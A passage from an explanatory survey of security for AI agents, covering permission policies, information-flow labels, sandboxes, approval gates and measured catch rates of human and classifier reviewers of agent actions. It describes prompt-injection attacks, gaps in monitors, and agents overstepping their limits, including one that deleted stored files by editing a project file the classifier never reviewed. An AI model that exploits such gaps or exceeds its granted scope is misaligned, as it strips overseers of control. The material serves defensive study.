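If the model writes a bad policy, the software will enforce it as written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's updates still depend on a model's ability to ignore malicious instructions in tool results. Surapani and colleagues worry that a manipulated prompt could lead PAuth to expect more than the user intended.

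Sharma and colleagues reply that translation happens once, from the user's own words, and that a service rejects any call outside the translation. A mistake should therefore nearly always cause an unnecessary question to the user instead of a breach. Four models made no translation errors on the AgentDojo tasks. Progent uses a solver that doesn't rely on the model's judgement, so a fooled model can propose an expansion of permissions but can't apply it.

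PAuth and Progent both handle missing permissions better than excessive ones. If a policy omits something the task needs, a call fails and somebody notices, but nothing fails when a policy allows too much. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the proprietary models usually chose enough permissions for the plan and often chose too many, which suggests that excess is the more common error. The danger is smaller for PAuth because even a wrong translation describes one particular call, which is useful to an attacker only if they want exactly that call. Progent is more exposed because its solver compares each new policy with the previous one, so it can't detect that the first policy was too broad.

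Permanent limits written by a person reduce this risk. Progent lets an operator write rules that no task policy can override, which are the operator's part of the intersection rule. If one of these rules capped refunds at £500, a model writing a task policy might still wrongly allow refunds to any Alder customer, but it could not raise the cap.

### Permitted calls that add up to a leak

Every rule so far checks only one call's tool and arguments at a time, so it can miss a harmful combination, such as reading Alder's customer list and then emailing it to Holt Joinery. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar leak that involved no attacker. A user asked an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 to start a new project with a configuration file copied from an old project, and then to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contained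 a private API key, so the two steps, each legitimate on its own, made the key public.

Forbidding the pair of tools would prevent this but also stop ordinary work. In interviews for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 9 of 35 developers of agent products had put access controls on their agents' data and tools, and some developers restricted combinations of tools to keep sensitive data out of the wrong services. Information-flow control is more precise. Software labels data when it arrives, copies the label to anything derived from that data, and checks the label before anything leaves the system.

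CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this for individual values. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its two models. One plans and never reads outside text. The other reads outside text and has no tools. For the confirmation email, the planning model might write this short program:

```
letters = search_documents("Holt Joinery billed twice")
address = extract("the customer's email address", letters)
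send_email(address, "We have refunded invoice A-3318.")
```

1. The planning model writes the program from the clerk's request alone.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it line by line.
3. At `extract`, the reading model goes through the letters and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address inherits the letters' label.
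5. Before `send_email` runs, a policy function examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

A hidden line in the supplier's PDF can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives that line. But it can still make the reading model return the wrong address. A policy that accepts only addresses from the clerk or from Alder's address book would catch the wrong address in step 5.

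The list of permitted readers protects confidential data. Alder's staff and Holt Joinery may read invoice A-3318, while only Alder's staff may read the customer list. A text that draws on both gets the overlap:

**readers(*a* and *b*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)**

The agent can therefore email the invoice to Holt Joinery, but not an email that also includes the list.

Two separate models are necessary because an ordinary agent reads everything into one context. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these systems, shows that such an agent could never pass a label check on `send_email`. Once it has read one untrusted letter, everything it writes might depend on that letter and so carries the untrusted label. When agents cooperate, they also have to pass labels to each other. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) does this by sending data to the next agent through a separate channel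 that its planning model can't read.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that defeats the separation. A homeowner asks the agent to let her daughter in and says that the daughter's ID is in a recent message. CaMeL makes the right plan, but the message also contains an instruction to use the attacker's ID, and the door system admits the attacker. A policy that rejected IDs from messages would prevent this, but it would also block legitimate requests of this kind, because the owner did want the agent to use an ID from a message. Labels record only where the ID came from, so they cannot establish that it belongs to the daughter.

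CaMeL also checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole program before it starts. It can enforce rules about order, such as "no refund before both invoices have arrived". If a program would break a rule, the extension returns the offending sequence to the planning model so that the model can try again.

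### Labels on tools instead of values

Ji and colleagues introduced SEAGENT in January 2026. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every agent and agents cannot override them. SEAGENT labels tools, agents and document stores rather than individual values, so it can work with an ordinary agent.

1. Before use, a model proposes labels for each tool, and a person corrects them. The labels cover what the tool acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or untrusted.
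2. While the agent works, SEAGENT draws a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to which others.
3. Before each new call, it compares the paths in the graph with its rules.
4. The most specific matching rule decides whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

The rule against reading private data and then emailing it is short:

```
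deny  tool A -> anything -> send_email
when  A.privacy == PERSONAL and A.sensitivity == HIGH
```

With `read_invoice` labelled as personal and highly sensitive, this rule would stop the agent from emailing invoices to a stranger. It would also stop the confirmation to Holt Joinery, because the agent read an invoice earlier in the task. The bookkeeping service could change "deny" to "ask", or give `read_invoice` a milder label and accept more risk.

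On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAGENT. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, with 214 tasks.

| Tools in the task | Correct calls, no protection | Correct calls, SEAGENT | Legitimate tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% |
| 3 or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% |

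The gains and losses here are small. In a separate test with SEAGENT's memory component switched on, correct calls in two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, and the average from 73.0% to 68.3%.

The zero and the low false-alarm rate come from different tasks, so they don't show that one set of rules achieves both. The two false alarms in the table occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. A bookkeeping agent reads outsiders' letters and acts on them all day, so the same rules would probably interrupt it much more often.

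### Why labels spread

Security researchers call the accumulation of labels "label creep". It happens because software can seldom prove that an output doesn't depend on a sensitive input. If the second of six tool calls reads something confidential, that call and the four after it carry the label.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how sensitive labels spread between agents. The simulation, which ran no language model, measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Longer tasks widened the gap between ordinary arrangements of agents and an ideal one in which agents share data only where the task requires it. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher when messages went through a central coordinator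 than in the ideal arrangement, because the coordinator picked up labels and passed them on. Adding agents, linking them directly and reserving a few for sensitive tools all reduced the spread, but none of these measures eliminated it. Linking all agents directly also created many more connections to monitor. The share of labelled calls overstates how many would be blocked, since a policy would allow many of them.

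Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need declassification rules, which let labelled data out under stated conditions. For example, a rule might allow an invoice to go to the customer it bills. Each rule also creates a way that data could leak, so someone has to write it correctly.

Labels can miss leaks as well. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES, a system that tracks labels through an agent's work, and found that it missed 23 of 40 implicit flows, in which private data affects what the agent does without appearing in the output. For example, if the agent emails a supplier only when Alder's bank balance is low, the email reveals that the balance is low even if it never mentions money. FIDES also flagged 94 of 140 harmless flows. The paper's own tracker missed three implicit flows and flagged one harmless flow.

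### Many small calls

The £500 limit applies to each refund separately, so it allows twenty refunds of £499. The policy at the start of this section has the same gap. Its rule checks each call without counting earlier ones, so it allows £480 on invoice A-3318 every time the agent asks. Zhou and Zhang describe how this can happen without an attacker. An agent with permission to buy one item gives the job to two sub-agents, each allowed to buy one item, and they buy two in total. Or a purchase times out, the agent tries again, and both purchases go through.

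The host can prevent this with a running total for the task, shared by all the agents working on it:

1. Before a refund, the host checks that enough of the limit remains and reserves the amount. It does both in one indivisible step, so that two agents can't reserve the same £480.
2. It sends the refund with an identifier that stays the same if it has to retry.
3. If the refund succeeds, the host counts the money as spent. If the payment service refuses it, the host releases the reservation.
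4. If no answer comes, the host keeps the reservation until the payment service confirms what happened.

Payment systems have long used identifiers to detect repeated requests, but Zhou and Zhang explain why these aren't enough for agents. If a £480 refund times out, an agent may replace it with two refunds of £240, which look like new requests. The reservation in step 4 still blocks them, because the original £480 may already have left the account.

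Limits on totals can apply to reading too. The Holt Joinery task needs two invoices, and an agent that reads 2,000 one at a time has copied Alder's customer list without ever requesting it. The host could limit the number of different customers whose records the agent reads in a day. That limit is hard to set because the month-end accounts may need every customer's records. The count also has to carry over between conversations, or an attacker could spread the reading over several.

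### Shells, browsers and sandboxes

Rules on arguments work for `issue_refund` because its arguments are an invoice and an amount. A shell runs whatever command the model writes, so its one argument can be any program. If a rule forbade the usual command for deleting files, the model could still delete a file with a line of Python. To judge a command by its text, the host would have to predict everything the program will do.

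A sandbox restricts the running program instead. If the bookkeeping agent writes a script to convert a bank statement into a table, the host can run it in an environment that contains only that statement and has no network connection. The script then can't open Birch's files or send Alder's anywhere, however it is written. File names must be checked as carefully as commands, because a file with a harmless name can be a link to another file. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called ZTAC that identifies the actual file before deciding whether to allow access, and checks again when the file is used.

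Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which does the equivalent for browsers by checking the messages they send to websites. In the GitLab task, it could allow the message that posts a comment on issue 745 and refuse the one that deletes the project, whatever the agent clicked. The website's developers have to specify which messages carry out which actions.

Adam and colleagues note that running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine uses considerable computing resources and keeps useful results inside along with harmful ones. A single sandbox around a tool server uses fewer resources, but it applies the same fixed rules to every user and task. They propose putting small sandboxes inside each tool, around every operation that writes a file or uses the network, with rules that the host sends with each call. Because a tool's developer might forget a sandbox, a separate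 program analyses the tool's code and reports any unprotected operation. It would catch a file-writing tool that also sends usage statistics to its maker when the tool's description omits this. In a preliminary test on one real tool server, the analysis found unprotected operations of this kind.

Even a tightly restricted sandbox doesn't check the contents of the messages it permits. In Adam and colleagues' example, the agent needs a connection to GitHub to publish the project, and the API key leaves through the same connection as the code. To block the key, the host also needs a label on the configuration file or a scanner that recognises keys.

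## What counts as an approval and which actions need one

A policy can limit the agent to one £480 refund on invoice A-3318, but it can't establish that Holt Joinery should get the money. The two March invoices look like duplicates, but Alder may have done the same job twice, and somebody at Alder probably knows whether it did. An approval gate lets that person decide, by making an action wait until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Long before agents, Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives human judgment a chance to intervene.

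Several other arrangements also involve people in the agent's work, and developers sometimes call them approvals.

| Arrangement | Example | Why it isn't an approval of the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The host tells the clerk "Refunding £480" and carries on | Nothing waits for her answer |
| Plan review | The clerk agrees to "find the duplicate and refund it" | Nobody knows the invoice or the amount yet |
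| Permission granted in advance | Alder lets the agent make small refunds without asking | Somebody judged a category of refunds, and nobody judged this one |
| Check after the event | A manager reviews a sample of last month's refunds | The money has gone |

All four are useful. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, suggests in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that people should be able to edit a complex plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. But if Alder has decided that someone must approve a refund, none of these replaces that approval.

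### The conditions of a valid approval

An approval is valid if it meets four conditions:

1. The approver has authority over whatever the action affects.
2. The approver sees the action that will run.
3. The approver can refuse, and refusing stops the action.
4. The approval covers that action once, for a limited time.

European payment law already requires much of this when customers authorise online payments. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the payment provider must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The payer's authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee, and the provider may accept it only once.

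The third condition is easy to weaken by accident. If the agent can reword a refused request and submit it again, an approver may eventually accept it. An approver who wrongly accepts a bad refund 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of accepting it at least once in ten independent attempts. The host should record refusals and show them with any similar request.

### Binding an approval to one exact action

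Suppose Alder overcharged another customer, Dean Interiors, by £40, and the agent proposes a refund that needs approval. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of university lecture slides, describes most of the following procedure:

1. The host prepares the complete request. It replaces "the latest invoice" with an invoice number, and adds the facts that must remain true, such as that nobody has refunded this invoice.
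2. It puts the request in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and the amount in pence. Otherwise "£40" and "£40.00" would look like different requests.
3. It computes a digest, a short value that a hash function derives from the text. Any change to the text produces a different digest.
4. It shows the approver the stored request.
5. If the approver agrees, the host records the digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random value that works only once. UT Austin's example expires after 15 minutes.
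6. Just before it acts, the host computes the digest of the outgoing request and compares it with the approved one.
7. It checks the recorded facts again.
8. It marks the nonce as used and sends the request.

With *H* as the hash function and *a* as the outgoing request, the rule is:

**run *a* only if *H*(*a*) = approved digest, the approval is unexpired and unused, and the recorded facts still hold**

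Suppose the refund changes from £40 to £400 after approval. The model might have rewritten the call after reading another letter, or a program might have misplaced a decimal point. Alder's clerks may refund up to £500, so the permission rules would allow £400. Step 6 stops the refund because 4,000 pence and 40,000 pence give different digests. The host can then prepare a new request for £400, which the approver can refuse.

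The system has to compare the approved action with the request that leaves the host. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for agents that operate web browsers, considers a page that swaps in a different recipient after the user clicks "approve". The design checks the recipient and amount as the browser sends them, and if either has changed, it cancels the action and asks for approval again. Comparing a digest of the whole request catches more changes, but it also cancels approvals over harmless ones, such as a new timestamp. Developers have to decide which fields to include in the standard form used for the comparison.

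A digest can't detect changes outside the request. Suppose the agent can also pay suppliers, and it asks to pay a £1,200 invoice. While the request waits, a colleague pays the invoice through the bank's website. The request hasn't changed, so the digest still matches, and only step 7 prevents a second payment. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give a similar example in which somebody blocks a supplier after an approver has agreed to the payment. Their system ties each approval to the current state of the task and the version of the plan, so the earlier approval no longer works.

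A short time still passes between checking the invoice and paying it. If both happen in one database, software can do them in a single indivisible step. An outside bank usually can't offer that, so the host should first mark the invoice as "being paid". This helps only if the colleague's route to the bank also checks for the mark before paying. Zhang and colleagues also mark an approval as used before sending anything. A crash between those two steps may leave the supplier unpaid, and somebody then has to find out what happened and approve the payment again. If the payment were sent first, a crash could lead to the supplier being paid twice.

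Even with all these checks, what an approver sees on the screen can differ from what runs.

### Effects that the request does not mention

A request to email an attachment needs to include a digest of the file's contents as well as its name, because the contents of `statement.pdf` could change after approval while the name stays the same. UT Austin's example, a request to publish a quiz, includes a digest of the questions. An approved file can also refer to other files, and *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026), which is about coding agents and software deployment, extends the approval to those files. It also cites other researchers who call it "approval laundering" when a record names the approved command but omits the command's further effects.

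Zhang and colleagues built a system called EffectMatch that checks the result as well as the request. In their example, somebody approves changing an invoice's status to "paid", but the database automatically adds a notification whenever that happens. EffectMatch makes the change inside a transaction, a group of database changes that software can still undo. It then compares all the changes with the approved ones:

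**commit only if observed changes = approved changes**

The notification makes the two sets different, so EffectMatch undoes everything and blocks the tasks that depended on the update. If it can't confirm that it observed every change, it doesn't count the update as a success.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on twelve business tasks whose approved results they had worked out beforehand. EffectMatch accepted every correct run and rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault, each tried three times. The faults were deliberate and occurred on systems that EffectMatch could observe. An outside bank won't hold a payment open for inspection, and nobody can take back an email, so for those actions a check on the result can only stop the steps that follow. Someone other than the agent also has to specify the approved changes in advance, because otherwise the agent would be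 checking its own work.

### Choosing what to gate

Approval takes time, and AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a reviewer leads to approvals without real review. Four properties help identify which actions need approval: whether anyone can reverse them, how much harm they could do, whether they affect people outside the organisation, and how much doubt there is that they are right. To illustrate reversibility, IMDA contrasts a meeting, which an agent can easily reschedule, with an email to an outsider, which is harder to undo.

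For actions with a cost in money, the choice is a comparison of expected values. A gate is worth having if

***p* × *c* × *L* > *k***

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* is the chance that the approver notices, *L* is the loss that nobody could recover, and *k* is the cost of the review. Suppose 2% of the agent's refunds are wrong, the approver catches half of those, and a minute of the approver's time costs 30p. The gate then pays for itself on refunds above £30. This is only a starting point, because *p* rises sharply if a hostile document is steering the agent, and nobody can put an exact price on a leaked customer list.

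For Alder, the result might look like this:

| Tool | Can Alder reverse it? | Possible harm | Outside effect | Main uncertainty | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_documents` | Nothing to reverse | Low | None | Whether the results are relevant | No |
| `read_invoice` | Nothing to reverse | Low for two invoices, higher for 2,000 | None | Whether the task needs the invoice | Only above a daily number of customers |
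| `issue_refund` | Only if the customer returns the money | Up to £500 each | Money leaves Alder | Whether Alder owes the money | Above £30, or above a daily total |
| `send_email` | No | Trivial to severe | An outsider reads it | What the text reveals | Yes, except fixed-format messages to addresses on file |

The daily totals catch a run of £29 refunds. The European Commission's rules also limit runs of small payments. A provider may skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to €30, but only while the payer's earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100, or number no more than five. It may also skip it for a payee on the payer's trusted list, but adding someone to that list requires authentication. Changes to Alder's addresses on file likewise need approval, because otherwise an agent that can edit the address book could avoid the approval gate.

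IMDA describes how one company, Dayos, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Some actions, like these, are better left out of an agent's permissions than put behind an approval gate.

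Software has to assign each request to a tier, and AWS advises against relying on a language model to choose the tier if it has read the same untrusted text as the agent. A hostile letter could cause the model to rate a refund as low-risk. The software should use fixed rules to set the tier, though a model can suggest one for the rules to check.

Permission granted in advance can reduce the number of approval requests. AWS would limit it to a specific command, resource or pattern of arguments, and would rule it out for the riskiest operations. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, keeps permission to edit files until the session ends, but can keep permission for a shell command until the project ends. It asks again if a previously allowed command looks suspicious. Alder might grant permission to "refund delivery charges of up to £10 this month", which leaves the agent far less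 discretion than "allow refunds".

### Timeouts and absent approvers

A gate needs one time limit for how long a request can wait and another for how long an approval lasts. The wait can be long. Sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense, and another sample sends a reminder after four hours and alerts a manager after 24. The approval should expire within minutes, because the host is ready to act as soon as it arrives. A long wait also makes it more important to check the facts again afterwards. Cloudflare's sample checks the expense only before the wait, so a developer who copies it for real payments should add the second check.

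If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not run. IMDA recommends refusing by default when the organisation can't reach an approver. UT Austin would have the host return the reason, the current state and a fresh proposal, so that whoever returns to the request can decide quickly. Refusal can also do harm, for instance if staff wages are due today. Alder can prepare for this by naming a deputy with the same authority and by having an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and a review afterwards. Passing the request to whoever is online would break the first condition.

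### Two approvers and batches

Alder can require two people to approve the most damaging actions, such as changing the bank account that receives its income. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* (2005) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for a lock with two keys. If different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Both people should approve the same digest, because otherwise one might approve £40 and the other £400.

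The host must also check that the approvals come from two different people. Cloudflare's sample code for several approvers rejects a second approval from the same user ID, but it accepts that ID as an argument from the caller. Unless the developer takes the ID from the login, one person could approve twice under different IDs. Two people can also collude, so a US government security control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, suggests rotating approval duties to make this harder. It also asks organisations to consider the danger of delay when safety requires an immediate response.

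Approving actions in batches saves time, but each action gets less attention. If the agent proposes refunds for 200 customers after a pricing error, 200 separate requests would be tedious, and a single request to "refund affected customers" would not specify an action. The European Commission's rule ties approval of a batch to the total amount and the specified payees, but not to the amount each payee receives. If Dean Interiors should get £40 and Holt Joinery £400, swapping the amounts changes neither the payees nor the total. Tying the approval to a digest of the full list of payees and amounts would make the swap detectable.

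A long list is still hard to read. The European Banking Authority published a question about how the batch rule could work for a file with thousands of account numbers. A digest solves the technical part, because it is the same length for two payments or 20,000. The host can show the approver the number of refunds, the total, the largest amounts and any new bank accounts, with the full list available. It should also compute a digest for each line. Then, if one refund in a batch of 200 changes before execution, the host can hold that one and pay the other 199.

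### When the approver, the data or the plan is wrong

The clerk who asked for the refund may not be entitled to approve it. Suppose the agent finds that Alder owes a customer £600, but the clerk's limit is £500. Her approval can't raise that limit. As Surapani and colleagues note, a user may request something that the operator's policy prohibits. The finance manager could approve the refund if the manager's own authority covers it, and the host should then run it under that authority.

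Below £500, the right approver depends on what the gate is for. If Alder is worried that the agent misunderstood the clerk, she is the best approver because she knows what she meant. Somebody else must approve if the worry is that she might refund a friend. Security standards call this separation of duties, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* describes as a way to reduce abuse of legitimate privileges by someone acting alone.

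An approval request can leak data. AWS recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning and the relevant sources, which helps them decide but may include documents they have no right to see. The retrieval rule for everyone who reads an answer therefore applies to approvers too. If a payroll file explains a refund, the host should either choose an approver who is allowed to read that file or leave it out of the request. AWS also suggests temporary web links for reviewers who decide by email, but anyone who receives a forwarded link can open it until it expires.

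The tenant boundary also limits what an approver can authorise. If the agent, acting for a clerk at Alder, proposes to read Birch's invoice, Alder's finance manager can't authorise it, however senior she is. The host should refuse the call before it reaches the gate, because she could learn from the request alone that the invoice exists. An accountant who serves both firms may approve actions for either, but the host should open a separate session for each firm and show only that firm's data in it.

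An approval covers one exact effect and never a goal, according to UT Austin's slides. Suppose the clerk approves this plan: "Check Holt Joinery's March invoices, refund any duplicate and email the customer." The agent later proposes a £480 refund on invoice A-3318. The refund fits the plan, but the clerk has not approved it, because the plan named neither the amount nor the invoice.

The host could ask her again when the agent knows the details. Or it could treat the plan as a permission with explicit limits, such as one refund to Holt Joinery of at most £500, and let the agent proceed within them. The second option is reasonable for a small sum, as long as Alder recognises that nobody will have judged the refund itself. If the agent next decides to refund February's invoices too, the plan has changed, and neither the approval nor the permission covers the new step.

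## How well people and automated reviewers catch dangerous actions

Alder can meet every condition for a valid approval and still lose money if the approver doesn't notice that a refund is wrong. The common claim that human approval makes an agent safe is true only if the approver reads the request, the request shows what makes the action dangerous, and requests are rare enough to hold the approver's attention. Several studies tested these assumptions in 2026, mostly with coding agents, and some compared people with a second model that reviews actions automatically.

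### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent outlines before it starts work.

Careful users could also produce these figures. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, someone who reads every one carefully will approve 97. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from repeatedly answering the same kind of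 question. To measure it, a researcher has to know which requests were dangerous.

### An experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested its automated reviewer, a classifier, on the same commands.

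| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

(Anthropic published the totals of 143 and 937 and the counts of 800 and 6. The rest follow by subtraction.)

If an agent proposed five such commands, the expected number of misses would be

**testers: 5 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 4.3**

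**classifier: 5 × (1 − 0.89) = 0.55**

The classifier is far better, but five commands still pose a serious risk. If its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44%.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

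The testers had less reason to be careful than people at work, because they weren't protecting their own code or data. The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous, so the classifier's 89% may not hold for subtler cases. Anthropic sells the classifier, and its post does not give the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked in the same sessions. That share matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on people who click through dozens of prompts, but it provides much less evidence about how well a finance manager would examine three refunds a day.

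A low catch rate also means that fewer actions are worth sending to a person. The earlier calculation for Alder assumed that the approver catches half of all wrong refunds, which made review worthwhile for refunds above £30. With the same error rate and cost, that threshold rises to about £110 if the approver catches 13.6% of them, and to £300 if the approver catches 5%.

### How Claude Code's classifier works

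The classifier is the second model that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode. In its March 2026 design, Anthropic set out the process as follows:

1. Claude Code immediately allows tools that only read, and actions that match the user's own narrow rules. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions.
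2. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
3. In the first stage, the classifier answers yes or no without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
4. If it flags the action, a second stage examines the same material with step-by-step reasoning and makes the final decision.
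5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a user, it stops.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to talk it into a bad decision. It doesn't see tool results either, which keeps hostile documents away from it. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. The drawback is that the classifier may lack facts it needs. If it reviewed a refund on invoice A-3318, it could not tell whether the agent had found that number in Alder's files or made it up.

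Anthropic's March tests show what the second stage gains and loses:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overeager agents: dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out: attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% amounts to about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

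By August, Anthropic had also given the classifier information on whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code was going to a public or a private place. The classifier should never approve sending secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Some of these changes followed a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

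Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment's findings, but users choose their own mode and may choose manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm. In a test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the models themselves rather than the classifier.

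According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan as of version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete stored files and old branches. A typical request is to clean up stale jobs for a range of ticket numbers, where some of the matching jobs belong to other people. Each request has an answer key that lists what the agent may touch.

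In April 2026, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were outside the permitted limits. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, or 81.0%. There were two reasons:

| Route | Forbidden actions | Missed | Permitted actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to project files, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |

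When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the project file that listed what was in storage. It was not trying to evade review. The bookkeeping service would have the same gap if it reviewed every `issue_refund` call but let the agent edit, without review, a spreadsheet that another program uses to make payments.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their 81.0% with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, while Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work. They also used a model to judge the actions, although a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

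Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the benchmark again in November to test newer versions of three products. Claude Code's classifier missed 54% of forbidden actions, OpenAI Codex's missed 93%, and Qwen Code's missed 80%. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. For instance, under the answer key, the agent might be allowed to delete only the user's own files, although the user had not mentioned ownership.

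Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request that named the permitted environment, the owner and the part of the project. They ran the same actions through the classifiers again, with and without the sentence:

| Product | Forbidden actions missed, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
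| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Yang and colleagues' analysis changes the meaning of the original result. It suggests that most of the misses came from missing instructions, although Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. A stranger reviewing the action would have had the same problem, but the clerk who made the request would not, because she knows which customers she meant.

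More capable classifiers did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Misses fell to 1 in 24 for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to answer in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Stating the limits helped the agents more than the classifiers. In 384 complete runs with the extra sentence, no agent proposed a forbidden action. But Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, so the stated limits were complete and correct. A busy user may forget a limit or state it wrongly. Clear limits also don't help if the classifier gives them too little weight. Codex's classifier rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it approved 16 of the 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk.

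### Rules that users write in advance

People who tire of prompts could instead decide once what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for tasks the participant had assigned, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

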